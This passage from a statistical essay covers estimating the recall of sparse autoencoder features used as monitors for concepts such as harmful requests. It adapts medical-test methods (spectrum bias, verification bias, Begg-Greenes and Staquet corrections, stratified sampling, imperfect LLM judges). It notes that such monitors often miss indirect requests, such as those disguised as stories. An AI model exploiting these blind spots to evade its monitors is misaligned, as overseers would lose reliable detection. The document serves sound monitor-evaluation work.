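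The miss rates are harder to interpret on their own. Karne had already required the features to fire in two languages, so a typical feature with a similar label probably misses more. But the study also counted some misses that a monitor wouldn't make, because it recorded only whether a feature was active on the last token of a sentence. A feature that fired only on the word "president" earlier in the sentence would count as a miss, although a monitor that checked every token would have caught it. The selection also didn't require the labelled concept to be in the sentence, so a feature that fired by mistake in English and Russian would count as a miss in Serbian when it was correctly inactive.

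### Spectrum bias

A medical test usually detects severe disease more easily than mild disease. If researchers try out the test on very ill patients, they will overestimate its sensitivity for everyone else, an error known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that a test developed where a disease is common will typically be less sensitive where the disease is rarer. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) reviews an example, a laboratory study of police officers trained to recognise the effects of drugs. The officers were less accurate with people who had taken a low dose than with people who had taken a high dose of the same drug. This was true of every drug tested at different doses, yet the study highlighted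 the results for doses three and six times the usual prescription.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, showed people four snippets that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People were right 64% of the time overall and 78% when the four snippets came from the strongest activations, so the strongest examples are unusually clear.

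Features also stay active more often when clear examples are reworded. Huang and colleagues sorted firings by how far the feature's score exceeded the cutoff for staying active. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the firings nearest the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A researcher who paraphrased only the second group would conclude that the features almost never fail to fire when they should.

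Any test that starts from texts on which the feature fires will tend to overestimate recall, even if it doesn't select only the strongest examples. Suppose that 6,400 of the 10,000 harmful requests in the invented corpus are blunt and 3,600 are indirect, perhaps disguised as part of a story. The feature fires on 5,760 of the blunt requests (90%) and 240 of the indirect ones (about 7%), which makes 6,000 hits and a recall of 60%, as before. Blunt requests make up 96% of the hits, so if a language model writes new requests in the same proportions, the feature will fire on about 87% of them. If the model imitates only the strongest examples and these are all blunt, the feature will fire on 90%.

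The size of this error has a simple formula. Let r be the feature's recall within one kind of text, such as blunt requests, and let the average and variance of r be taken over all texts that contain the concept. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of imitations on which the feature fires is

average of r² ÷ average of r = recall + (variance of r ÷ recall).

In the example the variance is 0.16, so the result is 0.60 + 0.16 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.87. The variance can't be negative, so under these assumptions the estimate from imitations is never too low on average. It is correct only if the feature detects every kind of text equally well, which the researcher usually can't check without finding the misses.

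The method of Tian and colleagues probably has both problems. Ten of the 15 snippets are the strongest available, and the prompt instructs the model to produce texts that "strongly activate" the feature without introducing new types of variation. These choices are reasonable for a measure of consistency. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) notes that an estimate from a narrow group of patients can still be valid for that group.

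Some scores may be too low because the generated texts had too little context. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens came before the token that was supposed to activate the feature, and the feature failed to activate more often in these texts. This effect is unlikely to cancel out the upward bias, but no one has measured the size of either.

Modelling some texts on weak activations might help, but someone would first have to check the examples, because weak activations are often false positives. Where the Arabic feature was barely active, only a quarter of the tokens were Arabic. Imitations of the other three quarters wouldn't contain the concept, so the feature shouldn't fire on them. Even with checked examples, the kinds of text on which the feature never fires would still be missing.

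Scores from generated texts should be treated with the same caution as early accuracy figures for cancer screening tests. Researchers often first try out blood tests and similar methods on patients with advanced cancer and on healthy people. The review *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (2026) advises readers to treat the resulting high accuracy as a development estimate until someone has tested the method on the people who would be screened.

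### Recall on ordinary text

One experiment, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), looked for concepts in ordinary text without starting from the features. Anthropic asked readers to treat these informal notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a concept as present if its rating was 9 or 10, and a feature as firing if it was active anywhere in the snippet. Because Claude rated snippets whether or not the feature had fired, the procedure avoids verification bias.

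The four features came from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which had presented them as good examples of interpretable features. Three of them, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, had enough relevant snippets to test. All three were inactive on most of the snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant. The brain sciences feature missed a clearly relevant passage about nerve fibres failing to regrow through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature missed one about the temple of Angkor Wat.

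Other features did better. One fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions, though it missed some with lower ratings. Its perfect recall on the top-rated snippets is probably an overestimate, because the researchers searched the whole SAE for the feature that fired on the most snippets, then measured its recall on the same snippets.

A recall below half doesn't contradict the sensitivities of around 0.9 that Tian and colleagues reported, because the models, the SAEs and what the features were tested against all differed. The brain sciences feature may respond very consistently to some narrower subject within neuroscience. It would then respond to most imitations of its own examples but miss much of the text about neuroscience as a whole.

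| Source of texts | In place of a gold standard | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text and a character rule | The rule | Recall on natural text, if a rule can define the concept |
| Generated imitations | Resemblance to texts that activate the feature | Consistency on similar, mostly clear texts |
| Paraphrases and translations | Same meaning as a text that activates the feature | How often firing survives a change of wording, language or script |
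| Artificial data | Truth by construction | Recall on that artificial data |
| Natural text and an LLM judge | The judge's rating | Recall on natural text, as far as the judge is right |

For a concept like harmful requests, only the last approach estimates recall on a natural corpus. Anthropic's version still depends on Claude's ratings, although different Claude models mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks. It also counts only texts to which the concept is highly relevant, so it too has some spectrum bias. Recall on all texts that touch on the concept could well be lower.

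The approach also needs a lot of text when the concept is rare. The fourth feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and 160,000 snippets, or about 20 million tokens, didn't contain enough passages about the bridge to estimate the feature's recall.

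## Checking a sample of the texts on which the feature is silent

To estimate recall on a natural corpus, someone has to label texts on which the feature did not fire. We assume for now that a trusted reader labels texts without error but has time for only 2,500 of the million texts in the invented corpus. Epidemiologists often face a similar shortage of gold-standard labels. A researcher can get a usable estimate of recall from 2,500 labels by controlling which texts the reader labels and accounting for that choice in the calculation.

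### Verification bias

Doctors usually order a biopsy or another invasive examination because a cheaper test came back positive. Few patients who test negative have one. A study that counts only the examined patients therefore includes most of the test's hits but few of its misses, and overestimates the test's sensitivity. It also underestimates the specificity, because it includes most of the false alarms but few of the correct negatives.

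The effect can be large. *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002) covers 14,273 patients who had a heart scan to look for coronary artery disease. The reference standard was angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Only 13% of the patients had it, and 95% of those had an abnormal scan. Among the patients who had angiography, the scan's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 13%. After correction, sensitivity was 65% or 67% and specificity 67% or 75%, depending on the formula.

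Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues (1996), in *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction*, looked at 2,688 patients who had a similar scan, of whom 471 had angiography. They also found an uncorrected sensitivity of 98%, but their corrected figure was 82%, plus or minus 6 points. The uncorrected figure was therefore the same in two groups of patients whose corrected figures were about 15 points apart, and it mostly reflected who was sent for angiography. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

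A company that evaluates a monitor from its own review queue will have the same problem, because its reviewers rarely read conversations on which the feature was silent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that when the result of one test determines who gets the next test, estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased.

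In the invented corpus, suppose the reader labels 500 random firing texts and finds the concept in 400, then labels 2,000 random silent texts and finds it in 8. Pooling all 2,500 labels gives a recall of 400 ÷ 408, or 98%, when the true figure is 60%. It gives a specificity of 1,992 ÷ 2,092, or 95%, when the true figure is 99.85%. The reader made no mistakes and both samples were random, but the pooled estimates are wrong because the reader labeled one in 15 of the firing texts and only one in 496 of the silent ones.

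### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard remedy in 1983. It uses the fact that the test result is known for everyone, even though the truth is not. With C (the concept is present) and F (the feature fires) as in the recall identity, Bayes' theorem gives

P(F given C) = P(C given F) × P(F) ÷ [P(C given F) × P(F) + P(C given not F) × P(not F)].

A computer can find P(F) and P(not F) by counting. The other two terms are the share of firing texts and the share of silent texts that contain the concept, and these can be observed only among labelled texts. Write V for "the reader labelled this text". The correction assumes that

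P(C given F, V) = P(C given F) and P(C given not F, V) = P(C given not F).

In words, the labelled texts contain the concept as often as the unlabelled ones, both among texts on which the feature fired and among texts on which it was silent. The chance that a text gets checked can depend on whether the feature fired, but does not depend further on whether the text contains the concept. Statisticians call such labels "missing at random".

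If N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of firing and silent texts, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the labelled texts in each group that contain the concept, then

**corrected recall = N₁p₁ ÷ (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀).**

| | Texts | Labelled | Contain the concept | Estimated total with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 7,500 | 500 | 400 | 7,500 × 400 ÷ 500 = 6,000 |
| Feature silent | 992,500 | 2,000 | 8 | 992,500 × 8 ÷ 2,000 = 3,970 |

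The corrected recall is 6,000 ÷ 9,970, or about 60%.

### When checking depends on the truth

de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that the data cannot test this assumption, because it concerns patients whom nobody examined. In the heart studies it is doubtful. A doctor who orders angiography despite a normal scan probably has some other reason for concern, such as the patient's symptoms. Those patients would then have more disease than other patients with normal scans, and the correction would apply their higher rate to everyone with a normal scan. If so, the true sensitivity is above 65%, although still well below 98%.

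Reading a text requires no surgery or patient consent, so researchers can draw silent texts at random and make the assumption true by design. It stays true only if every text they draw gets a label. Suppose the reader leaves 10 of the 2,000 silent texts unlabelled because they are long or unpleasant, and 4 of those 10 contain the concept. The reader then finds 4 misses in 1,990 texts, and the corrected recall rises from 60% to 75%. An LLM judge that refuses to assess the most harmful texts would cause the same error. Such gaps are common in medicine. De Groot and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which 54 of the 145 men who qualified for the reference examination did not have it, for unrecorded reasons.

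Reusing labels from other work is even riskier. If the 2,000 silent texts came from user complaints, 40 of them might contain the concept, and the correction would then give 19,850 misses and a recall of 23%. Uncorrected recall estimates tend to be too high, but a correction based on badly chosen silent texts can make them too high or too low.

A researcher who has only such labels can at least work out how much the recall estimate would change if the unlabelled silent texts differed from the labelled ones. If the unlabelled texts contain the concept half as often, 8 misses in 2,000 labelled texts imply a recall of about 75%. If they contain it twice as often, the figure is 43%. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) counted 48 methods for filling in or correcting for missing verdicts, some of which allow a patient's chance of being checked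 to depend on whether the patient has the disease. One popular method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing verdict several times from everything else known about the patient, so that the spread of the results reflects the uncertainty of the predictions. With texts, it is usually simpler to draw a new random sample.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Nearly all the information about misses in the running example comes from eight texts. If the reader had found seven, the recall estimate would have been 63%, and with nine it would have been 57%.

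The estimate swings more when the sample contains fewer misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, described a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients in which 40 of the 400 with normal results had a biopsy. The table shows how the corrected sensitivity changes with the number of cancers among those 40.

| Cancers found among 40 patients with normal results | Corrected sensitivity |
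|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

They found the same fragility in published work. A study of a test for human papillomavirus found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate from the study of 14,273 heart patients is much less fragile because it rests on 32 missed cases. Changing that number to 25 or 40 would move the sensitivity only to 68% or 62%.

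For 8 misses in 2,000 texts, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.17% to 0.79%. Across the 992,500 texts on which the feature is silent, that means between about 1,700 and 7,800 misses. With 6,000 hits, recall is then between 43% and 78%. This calculation treats the number of hits as known. That number is also an estimate, but its uncertainty changes recall by only about one percentage point in either direction.

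Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit and have to show that they found most of them. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways of calculating the interval for that purpose. The one he recommends takes both sources of uncertainty into account:

1. For the firing texts, start from a weak prior (equivalent to having already seen half a positive and half a negative text) and update it with the labels. This gives a probability distribution for the total number of hits.
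2. Do the same with the silent texts to get a distribution for the number of misses.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, calculate recall, and repeat 40,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For the running example, this gives an interval of about 44% to 76%. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives almost the same interval here but is unreliable when misses are few. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, where relevant documents were rare, intervals from that formula contained the true recall 86% of the time instead of 95%. With a formula that ignored the different sampling rates, the figure was only 70%. With the recommended method it was 95%, but the intervals were on average 28 percentage points wide.

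The familiar formula fails if the reader finds no misses, because it then gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. Finding none in 2,000 texts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss rate of up to 0.15%, which would mean nearly 1,500 misses in the corpus and a recall as low as 80%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own searches by the point estimate alone have a perverse incentive to read less, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss. Small samples also bias the estimate upwards. In one of his examples, with 100 labels in each group, the true recall was 25% and the average estimate was 31%.

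### How many labels a given precision needs

If the reader finds k misses and the true recall is R, the half-width w of the 95% interval is roughly

w ≈ 1.96 × R × (1 − R) ÷ √k.

If the sample contains k misses, the standard error of the estimated recall R is about R(1 − R) ÷ √k. A count of k rare events has a relative error of about 1 ÷ √k, and a small relative error in the number of misses changes recall by R(1 − R) times as much. The formula ignores the small uncertainty in the number of hits and is reliable only if the sample contains at least ten or so misses.

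If recall is 60%, the reader needs to find about 22 misses to get an interval of plus or minus 10 points. One silent text in 248 is a miss, so the reader would have to label about 5,500 silent texts. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would require about 88 misses and 22,000 labels.

The number of silent texts to label can also be written in terms of prevalence:

labels ≈ 3.84 × R² × (1 − R) ÷ (w² × prevalence).

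A concept that is ten times as rare needs about ten times as many labels. The term R²(1 − R) is largest when recall is two thirds, so a researcher who cannot guess the recall can plan for that value and will not end up with far too few labels. The researcher still needs a rough estimate of prevalence, which a small pilot sample may not provide.

Labelling fewer firing texts and more silent ones narrows the interval only slightly. With 100 firing texts and 2,400 silent ones, it would shrink by about one point on each side, and the estimate of precision would be much worse. To narrow the interval substantially with the same number of labels, the reader has to find more misses per text read.

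### Using a judge to decide where to look

Stratified sampling does this by dividing the silent texts into groups, or strata, that differ in how common misses are, and sampling each group at its own rate. An LLM judge can form the groups. Suppose a judge reads all 992,500 silent texts and flags 13,000 as containing the concept. Of those, 3,350 do contain it, and the judge overlooks the other 650 misses. The researcher knows how many texts were flagged, but not how many misses the judge caught or overlooked. The trusted reader again labels 2,000 silent texts, but this time 500 are drawn at random from the flagged texts and 1,500 from the rest.

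| Silent texts | Number | Labelled | Contain the concept | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 13,000 | 500 | 129 | 3,354 |
| Judge does not flag | 979,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 653 |
| Total | 992,500 | 2,000 | 130 | 4,007 |

With 6,000 hits, the estimated recall is again 60%. Applying Webber's method to each group separately and adding up the misses in each draw gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 65%. This interval is 17 points wide, compared with 32 without the judge, and the trusted reader does no extra work.

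The judge's verdicts only sort the texts into groups, and the trusted reader's labels determine how often each group contains the concept. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless text, the reader may waste a label on it, but this doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate would be unbiased even if the judge flagged texts at random, though the interval would be somewhat wider than with no judge.

Experiments on a related problem support this. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models answer multiple-choice questions correctly, using human checks of only some of the answers. They grouped the answers by the confidence each model reported. The models were often badly overconfident, but the estimates had almost no bias because they used confidence only to form the groups.

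How the labels are divided between groups matters a good deal. For one model, with 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. The theoretical optimum, known as Neyman allocation, achieved 2.41. It gives each group a number of labels proportional to

group size × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of positives in the group.

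Proportional division was almost optimal for that data, but it would be a poor choice when misses are rare. In the running example, it would assign only 26 of the 2,000 labels to flagged texts, and the interval would be about plus or minus 15 points, hardly better than the 17 points of simple random sampling. Neyman allocation would assign about 370 labels to the flagged texts and 1,630 to the rest, for an interval of about plus or minus 8 points. The split of 500 and 1,500 used above does practically as well. We don't know p beforehand, but a pilot sample or a cautious guess is enough, since the interval's width changes fairly little near the optimal split.

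If having the judge read almost a million texts costs too much, it can read a random 100,000 of the silent texts, and the reader can sample from the flagged and unflagged texts among those. This would widen the interval by less than half a point on each side, provided the reader still has enough flagged texts to label.

Any property known for every silent text can be used to form the groups, including whether another feature fires on it. The malware feature from the earlier example fires on 4,300 of the silent texts, and 2,500 of those are misses. Grouping by this feature alone, with the 2,000 labels divided optimally between the groups, would narrow the interval from about ±17 points to about ±11, without an LLM judge.

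### Weighting each label

Another way to do the same calculation is to let each labelled text stand for all the texts it represents. If a text had a one in 15 chance of being labelled, it counts as 15 texts. This is inverse-probability weighting. In the unstratified example, each labelled firing text has a weight of 15 and each labelled silent text a weight of about 496, so recall is

(400 × 15) ÷ (400 × 15 + 8 × 496.25) = 6,000 ÷ 9,970,

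as before. In the stratified example, a flagged silent text has a weight of 26 and an unflagged one a weight of 653.

Weighting is more flexible because it needs no groups. A researcher can let the chance of labelling a text rise smoothly with the judge's score, record that chance for every text, and weight each labelled text by the inverse of that chance. The chance must be above zero for any text that could contain the concept, and if it is very small, a single text can distort the estimate. Suppose the texts with the lowest scores each have a one in 10,000 chance of being labelled. If one of them is labelled and contains the concept, it counts as 10,000 misses, which could lower an estimated recall from 60% to 30%.

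In the stratified example, one unflagged text accounts for 653 of the estimated 4,007 misses. If the reader had found no misses among the unflagged texts, the estimated recall would have been 64%, and with two it would have been 56%. A better judge leaves fewer misses among the unflagged texts, but someone still has to read a lot of text that looks irrelevant unless the researcher can tell that no misses remain.

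### Groups that nobody checks

Without labels on unflagged texts, the reader can only put an upper limit on recall. Suppose the reader used all 2,000 labels on flagged texts, where a quarter of the texts are misses instead of one in 1,500. This would give a very accurate estimate of the 3,350 misses in that group and an upper limit of 64% on recall, but the 979,500 unflagged texts could contain any number of further misses. The labels would not even rule out the implausible case in which all of those texts contain the concept and recall is 0.6%.

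Choi and colleagues calculate limits of this kind for accuracy by assuming first that every unchecked answer is wrong, then that every one is right. The same reasoning, applied to recall in the original sample of 2,500 texts, gives limits of 0.04% and 99.9%, so the labels alone establish almost nothing about the corpus. An interval as narrow as 43% to 78% depends on random selection, so it isn't justified for a group with no random sample.

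For example, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed data on 403 men in a prostate cancer screening study who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Men were advised to have a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy. He had it because a computer program had marked something on his MRI scan.

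The correction extends the result of that one biopsy to the other 220 men, so it treats either all of them or none of them as having significant cancer. Day and colleagues found that correcting the figures raised specificity but barely changed sensitivity, which implies that his biopsy found no such cancer. Sensitivity barely changed because only one man was checked, and he was not chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that the tests miss few cancers. Day and colleagues repeat the advice that studies should send a random share of people with negative results for the reference examination.

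### When different texts get different standards

Researchers who can't apply the best reference standard to everyone often use a second, cheaper one for the rest. Epidemiologists call this differential verification. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray. Those who passed got a telephone call 7 to 10 days later, and the study counted them as having no significant fracture unless their answers gave a reason to bring them back in. However, 181 of the patients who passed also had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone who passed. The estimated share without a fracture was below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

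The telephone call may have been as good a standard as the X-ray. It may have detected the fractures that matter to the patient, while the X-ray also showed some that would have healed unnoticed. Similarly, a pathologist who examines a removed appendix may find a few inflamed cells in a patient who would have recovered without surgery. In both cases the two standards define the condition differently, so a sensitivity calculated using both is not the test's sensitivity under either definition.

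The obvious version for a language model is to have an expert read the few texts on which the feature fires and an LLM judge read those on which it is silent. The table shows what can happen if one applies the strict reading of "harmful request" from *Deciding what counts as a miss* and the other applies the broad reading.

| Reading used for firing texts | Reading used for silent texts | Hits | Misses | Apparent recall |
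|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5,600 | 2,400 | 70% |
| Broad | Broad | 6,600 | 8,400 | 44% |
| Strict | Broad | 5,600 | 8,400 | 40% |
| Broad | Strict | 6,600 | 2,400 | 73% |

The mixed figures fall outside the range between the two consistent ones. If the expert applied the strict definition and the judge applied the broad one, recall would be 40%, lower than under either definition alone.

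If the second standard is worse at finding the condition, the direction of the error is easier to predict. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a superior standard for positive results and a different one for negative results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Similarly, an LLM judge that overlooks indirect requests among the silent texts will make the feature's recall look too high, because those misses go uncounted. The judge's false alarms make recall look too low, and with almost a million silent texts they can easily outnumber the real misses.

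Even a single reader can apply different standards to the two samples. The reader may look harder for the concept when they know that the feature fired, or may see the whole conversation for firing texts but only a short excerpt for silent ones. Mixing the samples, hiding which texts came from which, and showing the same amount of context for each text will prevent this.

If two standards are unavoidable, *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013) recommends finding out exactly which cases received which standard, because some arrangements carry much more risk of bias than others. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each standard. For texts, it is usually better to have the expert also label a random sample of the silent texts, including some that the judge did not flag. The estimate then comes from the expert's labels,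 and we use the judge's verdicts only to decide how many flagged and unflagged texts to sample.

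## Using one imperfect judge as the reference

A researcher without a trusted reader can have an LLM judge read every text and treat its verdicts as the truth. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. To check whether pairs of SAE features really occur together, they had an LLM judge relabel texts to find the "true occurrence" of each feature's concept. Recall estimates made this way can be badly wrong even when the judge is very accurate.

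Suppose a judge labels the invented corpus with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the feature's. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 texts that contain the concept and 9,900 of the 990,000 that don't.

| | Flagged, concept present | Flagged, concept absent | All flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 5,400 | 15 | 5,415 |
| Feature silent | 3,600 | 9,885 | 13,485 |
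| Total | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |

The researcher sees only the right-hand column. The feature fires on 5,415 of the 18,900 flagged texts, so it appears to have a recall of 28.7%, less than half the true 60%.

The judge's false positives cause nearly all of this error. Its false-positive rate of 1% applies to 990,000 texts, so it wrongly flags 9,900. The feature is right not to fire on almost all of these, but each one counts as a miss. The 1,000 texts that the judge overlooks affect the estimate much less. The feature fires on 60% of them, just as it does on the other texts that contain the concept, so leaving them out doesn't change that proportion. Perfect sensitivity with the same specificity would raise the apparent recall only to 30%, whereas perfect specificity would give 60% even if the judge found only half of the texts that contain the concept.

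Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the exact size of the error when the two detectors err independently:

apparent recall − true recall = −(1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp) × (recall + feature's specificity − 1) ÷ P(judge flags),

where Sp is the judge's specificity. Here it is −0.99 × 0.01 × 0.598 ÷ 0.0189, or about −31 points. For any feature that does better than chance, the error is negative unless the judge has perfect specificity. Errors that the feature and the judge share add a further term, which can push the apparent recall up.

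When the feature has few false alarms, a simpler approximation works well:

apparent recall ≈ recall × judge's precision.

Only 48% of the texts that this judge flags contain the concept, so even a perfect feature would appear to have a recall of 48%. If the concept were ten times as rare, the judge's precision would be about 8%, and a feature with 60% recall would appear to have about 5%. A researcher who compared common and rare concepts this way could easily conclude that features are bad at detecting rare ones. The method would still rank features for the same concept in roughly the right order if their errors were independent of the judge's.

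The same problem may affect Anthropic's experiment in which three features were inactive on most of the snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. Counting only the highest ratings probably reduced false positives, but even a small false-positive rate would make the features' recall look lower than it was.

LLM judges sometimes accept much more than experts would. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists each reviewed 723 candidate features. The model kept 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common, so the psychologists rejected 183 of the model's 286. They were judging whether a feature was valid, not whether a text contained a concept, so these figures are weak evidence about a judge's specificity on ordinary text.

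Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a closer case in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest has used an LLM every day for over a year to estimate the share of its views that go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the LLM's positives wrong. The company therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Its experts find that most of the remaining false positives are borderline rather than harmless, so the strict and broad readings of "harmful request" would probably cause similar disputes.

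Making the judge stricter also helps with recall. With a sensitivity of only 60% but a specificity of 99.95%, the judge would flag 6,495 texts in the invented corpus, and the feature's apparent recall would be 55%. However, a strict judge tends to flag only the clearest cases, which can cause spectrum bias.

### Subtracting the expected false positives

A researcher who knows the judge's specificity can correct the estimate. Gart and Buck published a correction in 1966, and Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published another, which turns out to be the same formula written differently. Let F mean that the feature fires and J that the judge flags the text. Let π be the prevalence, R the feature's recall and a its false-positive rate, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Then

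P(F) = πR + (1 − π)a

P(J) = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

P(F and J) = πR × Se + (1 − π)a × (1 − Sp).

The last line assumes conditional independence: among texts that contain the concept, the judge is as likely to flag those on which the feature fires as those on which it is silent, and the same holds among texts that don't contain it. Multiplying the first line by (1 − Sp) and subtracting the result from the last removes a:

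P(F and J) − (1 − Sp)P(F) = πR(Se + Sp − 1).

Subtracting (1 − Sp) from the second line gives

P(J) − (1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1).

Dividing one by the other leaves R:

**recall = [P(F and J) − (1 − Sp)P(F)] ÷ [P(J) − (1 − Sp)].**

In the invented corpus, this is (0.005415 − 0.01 × 0.0075) ÷ (0.0189 − 0.01) = 0.00534 ÷ 0.0089, or 60%.

The formula subtracts the flags that the judge would produce if it flagged 1% of all texts regardless of content. This removes 10,000 of its 18,900 flags overall, but only 75 of the 5,415 on texts where the feature fires. The judge's sensitivity cancels out, so the researcher doesn't need to know it.

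In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues compared the Staquet correction with one that Brenner published in 1996. They simulated tests with known error rates and drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes, from 50 to 1,000 patients. The prevalence was 30%, and the reference was better than, worse than or as good as the new test. When the two tests erred independently, the Staquet correction recovered the true sensitivity in all three cases, although it needed more than about 200 patients when the reference was the worse test. The uncorrected sensitivity was more than 10 points too low, and Brenner's correction made the error larger.

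The version of Brenner's formula that they tested multiplies the number of texts the judge flagged by its sensitivity, and the number it didn't flag by its false-positive rate. This treats sensitivity as the share of flagged texts that contain the concept. In the invented corpus, sensitivity is 90% but that share is 48%. The formula would give a recall of 18%, which is further from the true recall than the uncorrected 28.7%.

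The Staquet correction could produce impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, and at a prevalence of 1% or 2% its average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. Its denominator is the judge's flagging rate minus the judge's false-positive rate. When the concept is rare, these two rates are close, and in a small sample their difference can be almost zero. Both corrections also failed when the two tests made the same errors.

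Different corrections can give very different estimates. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV, in which the reference was a biopsy with 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The cell test's estimated sensitivity was 65% uncorrected, 50% with Brenner's correction and 89% with Staquet's.

In a study of tooth decay, where decay was rare, the Staquet correction gave two devices sensitivities of 104% and 109%. The reference flagged 21 of 407 teeth, and the second device was positive on all 21. Using a specificity of 99.5% for the reference, taken from earlier studies, the formula subtracted about two expected false positives from the reference's 21 positives but only 0.3 from the 21 teeth positive on both, giving 20.7 ÷ 19.0, or 109%. The excess over 100% could be due to a borrowed specificity that was too low, errors shared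 by the device and the reference, or the small sample.

### Estimating prevalence from the judge's verdicts

Another way to use the judge is to estimate prevalence, the hard term in the recall identity. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many are ill, and explained how to adjust it. Solving the equation for P(J) above for π gives their estimate:

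**prevalence = [P(J) − (1 − Sp)] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).**

In the invented corpus, this is 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 1%. The recall identity then gives the correct recall of 60%.

Unlike the Staquet correction, this method requires the judge's sensitivity, for the Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence, and a separate measurement of the feature's precision. The prevalence estimate doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter whether the judge and the feature miss the same texts, as long as the judge's error rates are right for the corpus as a whole.

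Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the estimate to LLM judges that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. The share of correct answers plays the role of prevalence. They showed that the raw share of positive verdicts is too high when the true share is below

(1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

and too low when it is above. For the judge in the running example, the turning point is about 9%. At a prevalence of 1%, it reports 1.89%.

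Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of examples that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both error rates and in the judge's positive rate. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The correction greatly reduced the error in six models' estimated win rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. But with a tenth of the human labels used for calibration, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That may be precise enough to estimate a win rate near 50%, but not a prevalence near 1%.

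The calibration set doesn't need to have the same prevalence as the corpus. A researcher can include a larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic contains, provided the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless requests are each the same in the calibration set as in the corpus. This helps when the concept is rare, because a random sample contains few positive examples from which to estimate sensitivity.

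### Why the judge's specificity is so hard to pin down

Both corrections depend heavily on the judge's specificity. Suppose the researcher knows the feature's precision and the judge's sensitivity, but is slightly wrong about the judge's true specificity, which is 99%.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.44% | 136% |
| 98.75% | 0.72% | 83% |
| 99% | 1.00% | 60% |
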